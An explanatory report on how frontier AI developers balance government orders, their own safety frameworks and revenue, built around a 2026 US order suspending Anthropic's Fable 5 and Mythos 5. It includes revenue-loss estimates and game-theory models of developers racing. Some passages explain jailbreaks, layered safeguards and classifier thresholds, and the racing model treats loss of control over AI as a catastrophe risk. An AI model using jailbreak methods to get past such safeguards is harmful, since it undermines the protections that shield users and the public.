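# How frontier AI developers weigh regulation and safety commitments against revenue from their top models

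## Why law, safety commitments and revenue conflict over the top models

Frontier developers are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. Their newest models bring in much of their growth, but governments and the developers' own safety policies are also most likely to restrict those models, because some of the abilities customers pay for could do serious damage if misused. Developers therefore have to decide whether to sell a finished model, to whom and with what limits, under pressure from officials, customers and investors.

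These pressures conflicted in June 2026. On June 12, the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it could not check users' nationality in real time. The department lifted the order on June 30, and Fable 5 went back on general sale on July 1.

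### The companies and the authorities

Frontier AI developers are also one another's backers, suppliers and customers, so a restriction on one can cost another money. Weber and Renbarger counted five main competitors at the frontier in September 2025 (*Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap*). Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021, makes the Claude models. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned share sale, explains that as a public benefit corporation it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. OpenAI, its most direct rival, makes ChatGPT and the GPT models. Google makes the Gemini models, but it also owns a large stake in Anthropic, rents it computing power and resells Claude to its own cloud customers. Meta,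 the owner of Facebook, builds its own models too. It became one of Anthropic's biggest customers but has lately been steering its staff towards in-house tools, according to the Hindustan Times in *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, makes the Grok models, and Kahn (2026) lists it among Anthropic's suppliers of computing power in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

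The US Commerce Department administers controls on exports of commercial technology through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces the rules and can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models and the protections that developers build around them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

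### What a frontier developer sells

A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called model weights, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. Most frontier developers keep the weights of their best models on servers they own or rent, and sell access to the models. People type questions into an app, while businesses connect their own software through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. In both cases the model runs on those servers, and the customer receives only the answer.

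Individuals mostly pay a subscription, while businesses mostly pay by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. According to Kahn, businesses paying this way accounted for roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

Because customers never have a copy of the model, the developer can withdraw it worldwide within hours, as Anthropic did in June. This is impossible with an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer publishes for anyone to download. An order can stop further publication, but it cannot withdraw the copies already on other people's machines. Customers of a hosted model can leave almost as fast as the developer can withdraw it. Kahn notes that many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut their use or end the agreement with little or no notice, while Anthropic has to commit to buying computing power years ahead.

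The newest models matter so much to revenue because customers move to them quickly. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. 许's *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书* summarises a similar reading of the prospectus by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which says about 80% of that quarter's revenue came from models released since April and the rest reflects how long large companies take to upgrade. But a new model isn't necessarily the top model, meaning the developer's most capable one. Anthropic sells Claude in four tiers, one of which is Fable, and the 80% covers recent releases across its range. The figures show that a developer would soon lose revenue if it stopped releasing models, but not how much it would lose by holding back only its top model.

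Delaying a release also costs the developer revenue. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that open models trail closed ones by only about four months. If that is right, a developer that held back a top model for four months would face freely downloadable rivals of similar strength on the first day of sale.

### Why the same ability is valuable and dangerous

Software security is the clearest example. Some flaws in programs, called vulnerabilities, let an outsider break in. A model that finds them in a large body of code saves a defender weeks of work, but an attacker needs the same list. Their work differs only afterwards, when the defender repairs the flaw and the attacker writes an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. Even then the difference isn't always clear, because defenders also write exploits to prove that a flaw is real. The wording of a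 request often doesn't show whether it comes from a defender or an attacker.

Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. This claim is both a warning and an advertisement. The company gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of vetted organisations, for defensive work, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Fable 5, the version for the general public, runs on the same underlying model. The two differ in their safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks.

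Anthropic describes several layers of safeguards for Fable 5 and considers none of them sufficient alone. It trains the model to decline dangerous requests. It also runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block the answer when the request or output looks harmful. Afterwards, it analyses patterns of use to catch misuse that got through.

Safety and sales conflict most directly in the classifiers. A classifier lets some harmful requests through and blocks some harmless ones, and moving its threshold reduces one error but increases the other. Anthropic deliberately sets the threshold so that the classifier also stops requests that are probably benign. It calls this a safety margin, and it made the margin for Fable 5 much wider than for any earlier model. To get the June order lifted, Anthropic added a classifier that flags still more harmless requests during routine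 coding and debugging. These requests go to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, even though the programmer chose Fable 5.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks a single behaviour, which may be nearly harmless, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak for the model, but that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak and that someone will probably find universal ones in time. If Anthropic is right, a rule that allowed only models without any jailbreak would allow none, so the dispute is over how much risk is too much.

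### Three sources of restriction

Laws and government orders can keep a top model from customers. A law or public rule binds every company it covers, while an order can bind a single company overnight. Governments also apply a good deal of informal pressure. On June 2, 2026, the White House issued an executive order that invited developers to submit advanced models for government review for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly creates no duty to obtain a licence or clearance, as the law firm HSF Kramer points out. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its export powers against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which HSF Kramer calls the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models.

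A developer's own safety framework can restrict a model without any government involvement. The framework is a published policy on which safeguards a model's capabilities require before the developer trains or releases it. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that one of the policy's purposes is to monitor and reduce the risks of using AI systems to build more advanced ones. The company that writes such a policy also interprets it and can amend it, and the people who make those decisions know what a delay would cost.

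The market also restricts developers, though less formally. Customers can refuse terms they dislike, investors can lower a company's valuation, and cloud partners control much of developers' access to buyers. About 48% of Anthropic's revenue between January and September 2026 came through its cloud providers, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*. Some of those providers sell competing models. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they could favour their own products in price, placement or access to computing power, NDTV Profit reports in *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

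Safety commitments and revenue sometimes favor the same decision. Anthropic tells investors that failing to manage safety risks would harm its brand and results, so its safety framework and buyers' desire for a trustworthy supplier can both be reasons for caution. The two can also conflict over a single contract clause. To catch jailbreaks, Anthropic requires Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, which puts off customers who want their data deleted immediately. Anthropic acknowledges that this change "carries real costs for us with customers".

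Law and company policy both came to allow vetted organisations to use Mythos 5, but they differed over which organisations qualified. Anthropic had limited the model from the start to organisations it selected for trustworthiness and defensive use, while the government's order selected by nationality. Chatham House, in *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), recounts that Anthropic offered the EU access in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it within days. When the government let Anthropic resume limited access on June 26, the organisations it approved were all American.

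Governments sometimes want developers to set fewer limits. Earlier in 2026 the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security. HSF Kramer describes this as a response to the company's attempts to restrict how its technology is used. A directive of June 5 then told government agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit the government's use of their products. Within about a week of that directive, the same administration ordered one developer to tighten access for foreigners while pressing developers to loosen limits on the government's own use. Developers therefore cannot assume that the government has a single view of what makes a model safe.

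### Compliance, safety and restraint

Public argument about these cases tends to confuse compliance, safety and restraint, which are separate questions. A release is compliant if it satisfies the laws and orders in force that day. Its safety depends on how likely the model is, with its safeguards, to cause serious harm, and on how bad that harm would be. A developer exercises restraint when it chooses to hold back something it could lawfully sell.

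Fable 5 shows that a developer can meet its own safety policies and still be barred from selling a model. On the afternoon of June 12, Anthropic could lawfully sell Fable 5 to a customer in France. By that evening it could not, because an order had arrived by letter at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. The model had not changed, and Anthropic had judged its safeguards sufficient when it went on sale. The public evidence on whether they were sufficient comes largely from Anthropic. The company says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and the public knows of the CAISI testers' favourable verdict through Anthropic's description of it.

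The executive order of June 2 requires no clearance, so a developer could also release a model that failed its own framework, breaching its policy but not the order. A release that meets the policy may still be unsafe, because a framework records only what the developer thought to test for and how it judged the results. Anthropic concedes in its prospectus that it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee that it will get them right. The CBS News article *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* highlights a passage in which the company acknowledges that new models could arrive too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them properly.

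A developer's restraint is easiest to see when no government order requires it. In April 2026 Anthropic judged an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, too dangerous for public release and gave it only to selected partners. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks*, in The Indian Express, reports that the company also disclosed delaying the training of a powerful new model over security concerns. The June shutdown, by contrast, followed a government order. Anthropic went further than the order required by cutting off American users too, but it had no means of separating them from other users, and it restored both models as the government allowed.

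OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 falls between voluntary restraint and legal compulsion. In late June 2026, OpenAI released its new models first to a small group of trusted partners, reportedly because the US government had asked it to. The request had no legal force, so limiting the release was formally voluntary. But the request came within two weeks of the order against Anthropic, and HSF Kramer questions how voluntary cooperation can be when refusal may lead to export controls. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the caution was OpenAI's own choice.

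A law that covers every developer imposes costs on all of them, while a developer that restrains itself gives up sales that its competitors remain free to make. Anthropic warns prospective shareholders that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors that do not ...".

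## What a developer loses by withholding a model

The cost of withholding a finished model is the profit the developer would have made with the model on sale, minus the profit it makes without it. Lost sales are only part of this cost, and the developer recovers some of that money. Nobody can observe the profit it would have made, so any estimate depends on assumptions about what customers would have bought.

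### The parts of the cost

The most obvious loss is revenue from the withheld model. The developer recovers some of it immediately because customers switch to its older models. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it left its other models running, so a programmer who had been paying for Fable 5 could use Opus 4.8 instead.

The developer also saves the cost of serving the model, which is mainly the computing power that answers customers' requests. The saving depends on its contracts. If it rents chips by the hour, it can stop renting them, but if it has committed to pay for them for years, it owes the same amount whether or not anyone uses them. Paying for unused chips reduces the saving, so adding that cost to the missing sales as a separate loss would count the same money twice.

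A developer that withholds a model may permanently lose customers to a competitor, and investors may decide that the company is worth less. Both effects can last longer than the withholding. They are harder to measure than lost sales, and either could be larger than those lost sales.

Lost revenue also differs from delayed revenue and from lost profit. Suppose a bank planned to spend $1 million in June on having Fable 5 review its code. If the bank waits until July, Anthropic receives the same $1 million a month later and loses almost nothing. If the bank gives the job to OpenAI instead, Anthropic loses $1 million in revenue, but it loses less in profit if it can avoid paying for the computing the job would have used.

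### The 18 days without Fable 5

A simple formula gives the direct loss of sales:

Lost revenue = daily revenue × days withheld × top model's share of revenue × fraction not recovered by older models

For the June suspension, each term needs an assumption:

- Daily revenue is $127 million. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter was $11.56 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, and the quarter had 91 days. This assumes that the suspended days were average ones.
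- The suspension lasted 18 days, counted from June 13 to June 30. All of them fell in the second quarter.
- Fable 5's share of revenue is 5%, 11% or 25%. The model had been on sale for only three days, so nobody knows what its share would have been. The middle figure comes from the payments company Ramp, which found that Fable 5 made up 11% of companies' spending on Anthropic two months after release, as Fortune (2026) reported.
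- The fraction not recovered is 25%, 50% or 100%. The price of Fable 5's output was double that of the Opus models, according to FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026). If every customer had switched to Opus and used as many tokens, Anthropic would have recovered about half the money.

| Assumed share of revenue | 25% not recovered | 50% not recovered | 100% not recovered |
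|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $29 million | $57 million | $114 million |
| 11% | $63 million | $126 million | $251 million |
| 25% | $143 million | $286 million | $571 million |

Under the middle assumptions, Anthropic lost about $126 million, roughly an average day's revenue. Even the highest estimate is just under 5% of the quarter's revenue. By the same formula, withdrawing all the recent models behind 80% of Anthropic's revenue would have cost up to $1.8 billion.

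The estimates could be too low or too high. Anthropic was growing so fast that its revenue in late June was probably well above the quarter's average. By July its run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, had reached about $65 billion. That is $178 million a day, which would raise every figure in the table by 40%. But about 21% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from subscriptions, according to the research firm Sacra (*Anthropic*), and subscribers who have paid for the month bring in the same money with or without Fable 5. Leaving subscriptions out cuts the middle result to about $99 million. Ramp's sample is also limited to 70,000 companies that use its cards, as Willison notes on his weblog, and they may not buy the same models as the large enterprises that reach Claude through cloud providers.

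Anthropic's results are consistent with a small loss. Around the start of June, the company expected $10.9 billion of revenue for the quarter, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, and Stocktwits put its projected operating income at about $559 million. It later reported revenue of $11.56 billion and operating income of $974 million. Anthropic could still have lost sales while beating these forecasts. The Financial Times article *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users* attributes a slowdown in the company's growth in June largely to the government's limits on Fable, and reports that growth has since rebounded.

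FutureSearch, a forecasting company, updated its financial model of Anthropic six days after the order. It kept its median forecast of the run rate in May 2027 at $93 billion, reasoning that Claude Code, Anthropic's fastest-growing product, runs on models the order did not cover.

### Did the suspension save Anthropic money?

The research firm PitchBook used computing data to estimate that Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, was about 44% in the second quarter. At that margin, $126 million of lost revenue means about $55 million of lost profit if Anthropic avoided all the serving costs. If it avoided none, the lost profit is the full $126 million.

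The lower figure is probably more accurate, because Anthropic was short of computing power and could use the freed chips for other work. It had planned to include Fable 5 in subscriptions only briefly at first because it was unsure it had enough capacity. In the third quarter it spent $5 billion on short-term computing at higher prices, according to Sacra.

Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* suggested that the ban had a benefit for Anthropic. Developers often subsidise their most powerful models at first, and Anthropic had planned to include Fable 5 in paid subscriptions for two weeks before charging extra for usage. Axios argued that the government had in effect shortened the period in which Anthropic subsidised an expensive launch by cutting off access after three days.

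This argument is plausible for subscribers, because someone on a fixed monthly plan who asks Fable 5 a hard question adds to Anthropic's costs but not to its revenue. It is much weaker for customers who pay by the token, and they bring in most of the money. They paid $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and there is no public evidence that Anthropic lost money at those prices.

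Anthropic's saving on subscribers did not last either. It included Fable 5 in paid plans again after the model returned on July 1, and on July 12 it extended the offer to July 19 (Willison, 2026). The offer ran for 19 days instead of the two weeks first planned. From July 20, Anthropic permanently included the model in its more expensive Max and Team Premium plans, for up to half of a customer's usage limit. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributes this to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic therefore postponed the subsidy and ended up paying for a larger one, perhaps partly because the suspension had pushed the launch closer to a rival's.

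### Less time as the best model

The formula treats every day as equally valuable, but a top model's first weeks are probably worth more than its later ones. Early on, customers with very hard tasks have no good substitute and will pay a premium. Epoch AI found in 2026 that the median model stayed at the top of its capability index, which combines many tests into one score, for about seven weeks. Eighteen days is 37% of that time.

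Delaying a model's release shortens the time it can sell without a comparable rival, because competitors determine when that time ends. OpenAI put GPT-5.6 on general sale in July at a much lower price than Fable 5, and by July 12 Willison considered GPT-5.6 Sol clearly in the same class. Fable 5 had therefore been back for less than two weeks when customers could buy a comparable model elsewhere. In late July Anthropic released its own competitor, Opus 5, which it said came close to Fable 5 at half the price.

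But the model that ranks first on an index does not automatically sell the most. In July, with Fable 5 back on sale, the older Opus 4.8 accounted for 28% of Ramp customers' spending on Anthropic. Fable 5's share stopped growing at around 11%, and Opus 5 soon overtook it. Many businesses evidently prefer a cheaper model that meets their needs. Losing the most capable model for a few weeks matters less to them than Epoch's seven-week figure would suggest.

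### Customers with several suppliers

Sacra observes that companies often buy from both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new releases change which model is best at a task. This makes it easy for customers to leave a developer that withholds a model and to come back later. A company that already had both accounts could send its hardest work to OpenAI for 18 days and return to Anthropic in July. Customers would be less likely to return if switching had required them to negotiate a new contract and rewrite their software.

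A sudden withdrawal may also lead customers to spread their spending more widely. "You can't rely on something that could be switched off," Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank wrote in a research note that Axios quoted in June. Axios expected fear of regulation to discourage long contracts with OpenAI as well, although the order did not apply to OpenAI's models. A developer that withholds a model before anyone has bought it avoids this problem, because no customer depends on it yet.

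Small shifts in spending by large customers could cost Anthropic more than the suspension itself. Its five biggest customers accounted for about 21% of third-quarter revenue, an average of about $710 million each. If one customer of that size had moved a tenth of its spending elsewhere for a year, Anthropic would have lost about $285 million, more than twice the middle estimate of the loss from the 18-day suspension.

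Nothing published shows that this happened. By the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from about 950 a year earlier, and existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as before. But these are annual figures, and growth that fast could hide many departures in June. Customers also leave for other reasons. Sacra cites a report that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product.

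### Why growth slowed in the third quarter

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and by 47% in the third, to $17 billion. The suspension does not explain the slowdown, because any sales Anthropic lost in those 18 days lowered its second-quarter revenue, which makes third-quarter growth look faster. Adding the middle estimate of lost sales, $126 million, back to the second quarter reduces third-quarter growth from 47% to 45%.

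The monthly pattern also suggests that June did not cause the slowdown. In *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, Blodget (2026) used the $65 billion run rate to estimate July revenue at about $5.4 billion. Applying his method to the final figure for the quarter leaves about $5.8 billion a month for August and September. Growth therefore nearly stopped only after Fable 5 had been back on sale for a month. These figures are rough. If the $65 billion describes the last day of July rather than the whole month, growth in August and September was somewhat faster, though still far slower than in the first half of the year.

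There are several better explanations. Anthropic attributes a decrease of about $600 million between the two quarters to lower prices and contractual discounts. Blodget suggests a summer lull, a capacity shortage, or customers using cheaper Chinese models for some of their work. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing in the newsletter thezvi, points to stronger rival models and users' dislike of Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5. The Financial Times reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose 35% in part of the same quarter, so at least some customers were spending more with a competitor.

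The government's intervention could still have contributed indirectly. Mowshowitz also lists Fable 5's data-retention terms among Anthropic's problems that quarter. The Financial Times says the Trump administration imposed those terms, while Anthropic has presented them as its own measure to catch jailbreaks. If the newspaper is right, part of the harm from the June order continued after the order ended. The order would also have had a delayed effect if customers started testing alternatives in June and moved their work in August. No public figures support either possibility, and the slowdown can be explained without them.

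### Computing commitments and reported losses

Anthropic's accounts help show how long it could afford to withhold a model. Usage-based payments, which it calls consumption-based revenue, made up 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. In the prospectus it filed on October 26, Anthropic said it expected them to remain its main source of income. These payments can fall much faster than its computing costs.

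Anthropic's amended prospectus of November 2 lists about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Around half is due before 2031 and most of the rest by 2045. Anthropic must pay $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September 30, or $191 million a day, which is slightly more than its average daily revenue in the third quarter. According to the National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*, the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments because those agreements set no fixed amounts.

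Anthropic's large contracts leave it little room to cut spending. It has agreed to spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft, "regardless of actual usage". Its agreements with SpaceXAI will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expects in December, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

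Anthropic's reported losses are a poor guide to whether it can afford a pause. Its net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, but News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* attributes $94.3 billion of that to changes in the value of financing agreements. Most of these were convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. When the shares become more valuable, the notes do too, and accounting rules count the increase as a loss to the company even though it pays out no cash. The operating loss for the same period, which excludes these changes, was $1.26 billion.

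Anthropic held $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before its share sale, so a loss of $100 million or even $500 million would not have threatened it. Going a year or more without a competitive new model could, because the company signed its computing contracts expecting revenue to keep growing quickly.

OpenAI's position is harder to judge because the public figures come from press reports rather than published accounts. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* put OpenAI's run rate near $50 billion in October. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's had reached $80 billion by the end of that month, but Anthropic has not published this number, and its latest official results are in the November 2 filing.

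The comparison favors Anthropic. According to a Goldman Sachs analysis cited by 赵 in *Anthropic业绩“好但不够好”*, Anthropic counts everything that customers spend on Claude through cloud partners as revenue and records the partners' cut as a cost, whereas OpenAI counts only its net share. If Anthropic withholds a model and loses a sale through a cloud partner, its revenue therefore falls by the full price, even though the partner would have kept part of that money.

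### Pressure from the share sale

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus on June 1, eleven days before the government's order, so the suspension came while the company was preparing to raise money from the public. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, wrote that investors had to consider whether a valuation of nearly $1 trillion accounted for the government's willingness to switch off the company's main product overnight.

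FutureSearch tried to quantify that worry. After the order, it lowered its estimate of the chance of a share sale before May 21, 2027 from about 88% to 78%. It also cut its pessimistic estimate of Anthropic's market value, which it gave a 10% chance of being too high, from $750 billion to $627 billion. Its central estimates hardly moved. When the order ended, it raised the pessimistic estimate to about $720 billion. These are one forecaster's judgements, but they suggest that investors had more to fear from a long dispute than from 18 days of lost sales.

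Investors showed little sign of that fear by November. On November 18 Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the intended range of $70 to $78. About half of the institutions that applied received no shares, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). The shares closed at $97.17 the next day, WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reported. Anthropic might have got a higher price without the June order. Its prospectus mentions the order as the kind of government action that could happen again, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

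Still, a developer about to sell shares has good reason to worry about small changes in investors' mood. Anthropic expected to receive about $79.4 billion from its offering, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. A price just 1% lower would have cost it almost $800 million, more than any figure in the table above. Withholding a top model is therefore especially expensive in the months before a share sale, even if the lost sales are modest.

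Anthropic has about $230 billion in cash after the offering and a related private sale of shares, so it has less need to please investors in the short term. On the day of the listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that it would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure. The founders can keep that promise even if other shareholders object, because a special share gives them 50.1% of the voting power on most matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*.

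Votes do not remove the financial pressure, however. Many employees now hold shares they can sell, so a falling price would reduce their wealth. Anthropic also expects to rely more on borrowing, and its bonds are rated one step below investment grade. In the same prospectus that describes its safety mission, Anthropic tells investors that its success depends largely on continuing to develop the most capable models, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports.

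## Why competing developers move faster than they would agree to together

The revenue a developer loses by delaying a model depends on what its rivals do in the meantime. If every frontier developer held back its top model for the same three months, none would lose customers to another, and most of the missed sales would come later. If only one held back, the others could take its customers. A developer may therefore want everyone to slow down but still refuse to do so alone.

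A developer is racing when fear that a rival will get ahead makes it move faster than it would want the whole industry, itself included, to move. Developers can compete without racing. When GPT-5.6 undercut Fable 5 on price, for example, customers got a better deal and nobody had to skip a safety test. A developer may also rush without any rivals, because it is running out of cash or has misjudged a danger. Unlike a developer that is merely hasty, one that is racing would slow down if it knew that all its competitors would too.

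By that test, some developers describe themselves as racing. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for slower development of frontier AI, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Such statements are easy to make, though, and critics warn that government limits might mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

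### Two developers, two choices

A small table shows how two developers can end up racing when both would rather wait. Suppose A and B have each finished a model, and each can release it now or spend three more months testing it. The numbers are invented and stand for expected profit in billions of dollars:

- If both wait, each earns 10.
- A developer that releases early while the other waits takes 4 from its rival.
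- Each early release might cause a serious accident, followed by lawsuits and new restrictions on the whole industry. On average this costs each developer 1, no matter which of them released the model.

| | B waits | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 5, B earns 13 |
| A releases early | A earns 13, B earns 5 | A earns 8, B earns 8 |

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to release a model early or wait. If B waits, A earns 13 by releasing early and 10 by waiting. If B releases early, A earns 8 by doing the same and 5 by waiting. Either way, A earns 3 more by releasing early, and B faces the same choice. So both release early and earn 8 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

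A developer that releases early gains 4, but all of it comes from its rival, so the two together gain nothing. Each early release also adds an accident risk equal to a loss of 1 for each developer, or 2 in total, but the developer releasing early counts only its own loss.

If early release carries a larger risk, the dilemma can disappear. Suppose the first early release lowers each developer's payoff by 5 and a second lowers it by only 1 more, because the first has already done most of the damage to the industry. Releasing alone now brings 9, which is less than the 10 from waiting together. But once the other developer has released, waiting brings 1 and releasing brings 4. Each developer now does best by copying the other, so both could wait or both could race, depending on what each expects the other to do.

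The table simplifies the real situation, which involves more than two developers. They start from different positions and choose how fast to go as well as when to release. Because they release one model after another, they can watch their rivals and respond. The table also leaves out people outside the industry, who would bear much of the harm from an accident.

### Gan's model of three developers

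*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers that choose how much effort to put into building more capable AI. The model covers a "takeoff", which starts when AI can automate the engineering work of building AI models and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each developer divides its computing power between serving customers, research on capability and research on safety. At full speed, capability research gets 50%, safety 5% and customers 45%. Computing power doubles every six months, and research speeds up as the models improve, so the takeoff lasts 18 months. Halving the share for capability research to 25% adds only about four months, because a slower developer has more chips by the time it reaches each later stage.

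The danger is a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI. A powerful model is risky for as long as it is in use, and training a stronger one is risky because nobody yet knows its properties. Safety research reduces both risks. A year of it at the full-speed rate cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. A slower developer therefore knows more about safety at each stage but is exposed to the danger for longer. With Gan's inputs, the extra knowledge usually outweighs the longer exposure.

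A catastrophe at any one developer destroys the future profits of all three. If there is no catastrophe, each developer ends up with a valuable business, and one also wins commercial leadership, which is worth as much as the three businesses combined. A developer that arrives one year before two tied rivals has a 55% chance of winning that leadership, compared with one third if all three arrive together.

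Each developer then decides whether one more month of delay is worth it. The benefit is a fall in cumulative hazard, which is the sum of the monthly risks. (A risk of 1% a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12, or an 11% probability of catastrophe.) A racing developer accepts the month only if cumulative hazard falls by at least:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

- N is the number of developers, here 3.
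- r is the discount rate, 0.25% a month, which measures how much less a profit is worth when it arrives a month later.
- κ is the strength of the contest, 7.5% a month, which measures how much a month's head start improves the odds against a rival.
- π is the prize's share of the industry's final value, here one half.

The first term is 0.75% and the second is 7.5%, so the racing developer requires a fall of about 8.3%. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for all three developers, the required fall is only r, or 0.25%. The second term disappears because nobody's chance at the prize changes if everyone slows down together. The first term shrinks from 3r to r because the danger to all three businesses counts under the rule, whereas a racing developer considers only the danger to its own.

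| What decides the pace | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race for the prize, but each counts all the danger its research adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| They choose separately, but speed does not help to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
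| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The 37 months come from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates to the 3.1% share. The paper also gives a probability of 4.1% under a common rule, assuming every developer devotes 25% of its computing power to safety. Under the same assumption, the probability for racing developers is 53.6%, so the 4.1% should be compared with that figure, not with 75%.

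The common rule works so well partly because it leaves capability research with only 6 of every 10,000 chips for almost six years. A rule that could delay the end of the takeoff by at most a year would still leave a 47% probability of catastrophe.

### How much the prize explains

Removing the contest, so that the prize no longer depends on speed, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%. This closes 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule. Removing the contest has a smaller effect if the developers first start counting all the danger that their own research adds. Counting that danger lowers the probability to 33% while they are still competing for the prize, and removing the contest afterwards closes the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65% of the gap.

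The order matters because the two forces multiply. A developer that counts only a third of the danger gives every private benefit of speed, including a better chance at the prize, three times as much weight relative to the danger.

The contest also explains less of the gap when the danger is smaller. When Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap if it is counted first and 20% if it is counted second, an average of 44%. Disregard for the danger to rivals then explains more of the gap than the contest does.

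All these figures rest on illustrative inputs. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing developers put half their computing power into capability research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for developers to race that fast, but it cannot show that they are racing.

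For some inputs, such as a takeoff shorter than about 13 months, no contest strength gives that result. A shorter takeoff packs the same danger into fewer months, which makes each month of exposure worse, so hurrying through the danger avoids more risk. Developers still race, however. With the contest strength held at 7.5%, they put 95% of their computing power into capability research in a 12-month takeoff.

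The fit also fails if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, because developers would exceed the 50% share even without competing. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates are 5% to 10%, below that limit, although those surveys do not assume a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous.

The model leaves out revenue, its most important omission for a company with products to sell. Customers use 45% of the computing power in the model, but their payments don't count towards the developers' final payoff. In practice, revenue can reward either speed or delay. Slowing research can free chips to serve paying customers, which would have been valuable to Anthropic when it was short of capacity in 2026. But most of Anthropic's revenue comes from recent models, so speed brings in money every quarter, long before anyone wins a final prize.

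Gan's developers also cannot finish a model and keep it off general sale, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. Withholding a model can prevent outsiders from misusing it, but it does not slow this sort of race unless research slows too.

### More competitors, more speed

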